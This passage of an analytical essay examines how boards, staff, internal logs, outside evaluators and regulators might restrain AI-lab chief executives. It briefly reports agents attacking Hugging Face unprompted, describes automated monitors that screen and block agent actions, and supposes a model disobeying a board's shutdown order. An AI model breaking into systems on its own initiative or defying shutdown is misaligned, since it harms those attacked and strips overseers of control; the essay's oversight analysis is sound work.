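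The companies also chose what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes public evidence on automated research as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind that conclusion, and said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

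METR later made its own estimate from inside Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, says METR found that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Employees in informal Slack polls had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, far above METR's estimate. Readers have to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic removed, before publication, most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

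METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. Doubling researchers' output would let a lab do the same work with half as many people. But a lab racing its competitors can keep everyone and move twice as fast, and would then still depend on them.

### Are the remaining staff harder to replace?

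There is good evidence that a walkout would still cripple a lab in 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approval. The Decoder reported that human code review had become a bottleneck at the company. If most of the reviewers left, much of the agents' work would quickly stall.

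The lab's dependence on its reviewers may not last. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder. That would cut staff at least a hundredfold, compared with 25-fold in the invented lab. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies also have a strong reason to automate review if it is the bottleneck.

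Business Today reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen from 27 to 9 percent. Senior hires are probably harder to replace, but they tend to have more equity to lose and closer ties to management.

Senior people do sometimes object, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki was appealing to the whole industry, and Altman held similar views, so the appeal does not show that a chief scientist would refuse to carry out a chief executive's plan. But a lab with 20 researchers would find it very hard to replace its chief scientist, and one refusal might be enough to restrain the chief executive.

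Automation could also mean that fewer employees know about an experiment and can report it. OpenAI says that attendance has fallen in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers now take many of these problems to agents. This probably saves time, but colleagues who would have learned about an experiment by helping with it may now never hear of it.

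### Training models to refuse

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the lab's own leaders. Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic gives the same reason as Davidson and colleagues, which is that such attempts have historically needed many people's cooperation.

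The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic intends, but there is no public record of a model refusing an improper order from its own lab's chief executive. The document also covers only Anthropic's mainstream, general-access models, so a specialised internal model might follow different rules.

A model's refusal is also easier to remove than a workforce's. Hundreds of researchers each make their own judgment, and no manager can change them all quickly. Copies of one model share the same training, so they will tend to all refuse or all comply, and whoever controls the training can produce a version that complies. A model's refusal therefore restrains a chief executive only if someone outside the executive's control can check which version is running and what instructions it has received.

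In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) asked Davidson about the downsides of AI systems that are loyal to the law. Such loyalty would not fully restrain a chief executive, because many reckless decisions are legal, including some premature releases. A model could also misread an unclear law and disobey a proper order, such as a board's instruction to shut it down. Narrower rules against falsifying test results, deceiving directors or tampering with logs would be easier to test and would cover much of what a board needs.

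The attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had ordered, shows how unreliable such training could be. If developers cannot yet stop agents from breaking into a company on their own initiative, they cannot count on those agents to refuse a chief executive who gives them a persuasive reason to break in.

### Logs that a board could read

Logs of internal use could let directors see what a chief executive is asking the models to do, even if no employee comes forward. Much of the technology for this already exists. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that one in 47,000 decisions was blocked. There were more than a billion decisions that month,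 so at least 21,000 were blocked. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for more automated checks and sends around 50 to people.

OpenAI keeps detailed records of computing use. After it tightened security on its Astra model in August, it could report that the computing power assigned to a group of Astra-class training jobs fell by 59.2 percent in a week, and that other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A board could use records like these to detect a large project that nobody had mentioned.

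But the companies built these monitors mainly to catch agents that misbehave. An agent that carries out a chief executive's improper order may look normal. People review the 50 weekly cases at Anthropic, but there is no public report that any reach the directors or the trustees. A log could restrain a chief executive only if it covered senior managers' instructions and the chief executive could not dismiss whoever kept it.

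In 2023, OpenAI's directors could have used such a record to check Mira Murati's screenshots against everything else Altman had written. Altman might also have had a fairer hearing, since a complete record would include messages that supported his side.

Logs also record when employees use an internal model to draft a petition or collect evidence, so a chief executive who can read them will know who is organising. Restricting managers' access to staff logs would matter as much as giving directors access to managers' logs.

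Outside evaluators could read the logs on the board's behalf. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. That would let them check much of what management tells the directors. But ordinary employees may not be able to see how the chief executive uses the models, so the evaluators would need explicit permission to examine that use. They would also need permission to report to the directors and trustees without management editing their findings.

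## How private checks compare with public oversight

Evaluators who work inside a lab can stay only while the company lets them. Advocates of state control see a similar weakness in every private check, because whoever runs a company or holds most of its votes can usually rewrite its rules. These advocates would put the most advanced AI under the institutions that already control armies.

### The argument for a state-run project

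Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to initially be the most powerful military weapon in existence. Democracies have long held that elected governments should control such weapons, so he thinks leaving this one to a company would be the radical choice. He compares it to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal, and he also objects to giving a "random nonprofit board" that role. He thinks a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the government, because AI would by then have replaced most of the employees who might have refused to help.

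Aschenbrenner calls his reasoning Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-tested institutions more than newly designed ones. The US army could seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept it under civilian control for more than two centuries. He writes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

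He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up. If AI systems began to improve their successors within months, someone would have to decide from ambiguous test results whether to delay a training run, amid intelligence reports that China was catching up. He thinks this would be more like fighting a war than writing safety standards. He is confident that start-ups would handle it worse than a government, but not that a government would handle it well.

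His project would not have to nationalise the labs. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

The dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur supports Aschenbrenner's view of the state. In April 1951 President Harry Truman removed MacArthur from command in Korea for publicly challenging his war policy. MacArthur was far more popular than Truman and came home to enormous crowds, but the army obeyed his successor at once. OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they gave in after four days. Soldiers accepted Truman's order because they recognised the authority of his office, whatever they thought of his decision, while few people at OpenAI saw the nonprofit board's authority that way.

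### A government project also has a head

State control would put a strong check on an AI project's manager but a weak one on the president directing it. The president could dismiss the manager, as Truman could dismiss a general, but Congress would have to impeach and convict to remove the president. That takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate has never convicted a president. Presidential elections are held every four years, while Aschenbrenner expects the decisive events to take about one year.

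Even a manager can become very hard to remove. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972. Several presidents wanted to replace him, but none did, because he was popular and kept files on politicians. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The head of a state AI project could have far better tools than Hoover had for learning what politicians wanted to hide.

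*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several. A single project would have no competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would not need to sell its best models to keep up with rivals, so everyone else would probably have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Its designers could set limits, such as a ban on political lobbying, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

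Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows the value of a lab's independence from the government. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the military's terms and go to court. In a state-run project, an official who objected would have been arguing with a superior, and the public might never have heard about it.

Secrecy would make such a project harder to oversee. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. (Officials did tell a few congressional leaders in 1944, when they needed more money.) He suggests the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. Senators could then question each nominee once, but they would need staff with security clearances and technical advice to judge what the project did afterwards.

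Aschenbrenner's security measures would weaken employees too. Researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", yet staff get most of their leverage over a lab from being able to resign. His own case for the state also relies partly on people who refuse illegal orders.

Some later plans for a national project take these problems into account. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that traditional checks and balances were not designed for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes separating the people who measure catastrophic risk from those who manage it. It also proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. The board would resemble OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but with statutory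 authority. It would still need reliable information about what the managers were doing, and members willing to slow down a project that the president wanted to hurry.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it is very unsure. It says it could be wrong if regulation failed to stop private labs from racing one another, or if several labs could not protect their models from theft. Its disagreement with Aschenbrenner therefore depends largely on whether governments can regulate private labs well enough and soon enough to make owning them unnecessary.

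### Regulating a lab without owning it

People who want the government to "control" AI often don't distinguish between owning a lab and regulating it. A government that owns a lab chooses its goals, appoints its managers and loses something when the lab slows down. A regulator sets limits on someone else's project and doesn't need it to succeed.

From the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Critics said it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a separate agency. A state-run AI project would have the same conflict unless a body outside the project regulated it.

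California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, mainly requires disclosure. It places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a chief executive can misuse a model without releasing it.

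The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. The company also writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an exchange published by thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework the weaker of the two and said it has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

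New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Neither New York's law nor California's lets an official halt a release because a model is dangerous. Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers, through SB 315.

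The European Union can do more. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, using the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in revenue. But a withdrawal order would apply only to the European market, so an American chief executive could keep using the model in the United States.

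The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a lab that misled the public about its safety testing, although it does not license AI models. Such deception cases often end with an order that binds the company for many years.

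The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked labs for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Skadden describes the framework as voluntary in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

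The administration has also opposed binding state rules. A Republican bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Even a regulator that is independent of the labs may depend on politicians who do not want it to act.

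Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, originally barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a bill would set a national minimum that California could exceed.

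The midterm elections improved the prospects for legislation. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the firm finds that members of both parties are interested in frontier safety rules, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

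Chief executives also help write the laws that would restrain them. Amodei says he argued publicly in June 2026 that the government should have the power to block releases. Anthropic later sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the draft would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model, and thezvi wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing. Amodei may sincerely want a strong federal law, but legislators still need advisers who don't work for the labs.

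### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed for their companies. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

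Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure someone fixes the problems they find.

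A lab's promise to have an auditor report to a board committee could be valuable, because the auditor can tell directors about a failed test that management would prefer to explain away.

The accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". That text has no procedure for halting a release or for dealing with a chief executive who refuses to cooperate. At Meta and SpaceX, such a committee would consist of directors whom the founder can replace. It could do more at Google, because Pichai does not control the shareholder vote, though Larry Page and Sergey Brin could still overrule it.

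Nobody can sue to enforce the accord itself. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatures may still have some legal effect, because the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. But these promises are vague, and the FTC would have to choose to bring a case.

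FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

The group must report within 120 days, by early February 2027. MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that the group is considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton said that developers are responsible for what their products do. If the government adopts mandatory reports, it will rely somewhat less on labs to police themselves.

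### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over METR

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not other labs followed.

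Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact certain material, such as customer data and details of model design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio are also working as evaluators.

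These terms are much better than METR's early ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the organisation's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, and METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the labs.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

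The writer Kevin Bass alleged in a widely read post that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it. METR says in its policy that it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company, though labs give it substantial free use of their models. Even if Bass is right, METR would not profit directly from a favourable report. But its staff might still worry about offending its funders, so broader funding would help.

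Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

METR's conduct so far suggests that its social ties have not kept it quiet. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that development at the company had sped up, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. METR had also negotiated the right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions, and it did so.

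Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what had caused the acceleration would help other labs go faster. He also said the assessment was separate from the new embedded programme. He has a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it does not justify withholding the unredacted report from Anthropic's trustees, its independent directors or a government agency that can keep secrets.

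Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors when they find something embarrassing. Banking regulators can also order changes and remove an executive for serious enough misconduct. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs the company's goodwill to come back. A law requiring every large lab to admit accredited evaluators would solve much of this problem without changing who the evaluators are.

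### The same four questions

The table puts private checks, a regulator of a private lab and a state-run project through the tests used for the companies.

| | Private check | Regulator of a private lab | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal power** | Usually strong, because directors can dismiss the chief executive; very weak at SpaceX, where Musk's own votes protect him | Limited: the EU can withdraw a model from its market, while California and New York mainly require disclosure | Strong over the project's manager, whom superiors can dismiss; weak over a president |
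| **Information** | Poor when directors rely on managers; better if staff or auditors report to them directly | A legal right to documents and reports, but often after the event and with few specialists to read them | Superiors can demand everything, but secrecy keeps out courts, journalists and most legislators |
| **Willingness** | Often low, because directors, investors and staff gain from growth | Depends on elections: state attorneys general have acted, while the White House has resisted binding rules | Low if the government thinks it is in a race, because the overseer wants the product |
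| **Survival of the decision** | Doubtful: OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a dismissal in four days | Good once a court upholds it, though a company can appeal or lobby to change the law | Good, because officials usually obey the office; a bad decision also lasts |

The regulator's clearest advantage is that its decisions tend to last. Zuckerberg could not use his majority of Meta's votes to undo the company's child-safety settlement with the states. But none of the AI laws described above lets a regulator dismiss a lab's chief executive, a power that boards ordinarily have.

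Regulators in other fields have come close to removing a chief executive. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk for misleading investors by claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled within days, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, but remained chief executive. Tesla agreed to add two independent directors. The commission could point to a specific false statement, and Musk had much to lose because it was asking a court to bar him from running any public company.

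The case for state ownership looks strongest if the danger is a disobedient manager and weakest if it is the government itself. State ownership would also remove the outside checks that remain when a private lab's own overseers fail. If Anthropic's trustees failed to stop a reckless release, the European Commission could still act, a competitor might expose the problem, and employees could take their evidence to an attorney general. If the overseers of a single national project failed, nobody outside it would have comparable technology or know all the facts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide for itself whether to hand power back.

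Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that several competing labs would also be dangerous, and that countries do not control nuclear weapons by letting companies build rival arsenals. That is a good reason to regulate all the labs at once, but it would justify government ownership only if regulation had failed or could not work in time. American regulation is too new and too weak for anyone to tell whether either is true, since no federal law yet lets an agency stop a dangerous release.

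### How law can strengthen a board

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook shows how a regulator can strengthen a private check inside a founder-controlled company. Besides imposing a $5 billion penalty, the order required an independent privacy committee on the board and made its members harder to remove. It also required an outside assessor to review the company's privacy programme and Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter. A false certification would expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

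Shareholders could not have imposed any of these terms, because Zuckerberg controlled the vote. The order did not end Meta's privacy disputes, but it gave the FTC a legal basis for demanding changes, and the assessor gave the agency evidence. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order, citing weaknesses that the assessor had found. Meta disputed the FTC's claims. The White House Accord also has an outside reviewer and a board committee, but it lacks the personal certificate, the protection for committee members and the penalties.

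Law can also make directors more willing to act. The business judgment rule protects directors who tolerate a lawful risk, but not those who knowingly let management break the law. Because SB 53 can make it illegal to skip a promised safety review, directors who knowingly ignore a skipped review could be sued for breaching their duty of loyalty. Even SpaceX's rules allow its largest shareholders to sue over a knowing violation of the law.

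Such a law might have helped OpenAI's board in November 2023. Murati thought Altman had misled her about a safety review. If state law had required that review, the directors could have told staff they were investigating a possible breach, and the attorney general could have demanded the records. Employees might still have wanted Altman back, but they would have been given a concrete reason for his dismissal, and Microsoft might have been slower to offer him a job.

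Rules that cover every lab would also change what staff and investors can threaten. If OpenAI's board had refused to release a model because it failed a legally required test, the same test would have applied at Microsoft, where the staff were threatening to go. Employees could still have protected their pay by moving, but the move would not have exempted the model from the test. Such rules would also address the complaint in "Pacing the Frontier" that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind.

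A legislature could make a board's safety decisions directly enforceable. It could forbid the release of a frontier model until an independent board committee had filed a signed approval with a regulator. A chief executive who released a model without that approval would be breaking the law, and cloud providers and customers would have reason to refuse the model. California can already sue OpenAI over its agreement with the state, but that agreement covers only one company.

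Private checks can help the state in return. A regulator with a few dozen specialists cannot watch every experiment at every lab, so it needs employees who report problems, evaluators who can read the logs and directors who keep proper records.

Law can also weaken a board. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on experts whom the company has selected with reasonable care, so a favourable audit protects them if a release later goes wrong. If the audit is shallow, they get the protection without learning much about the model. A chief executive can then tell any worried director that the company has met every legal requirement. Legislators can reduce this danger by barring management from choosing the auditor and requiring the auditor to tell the directors which tests it could not perform and which evidence it never saw.
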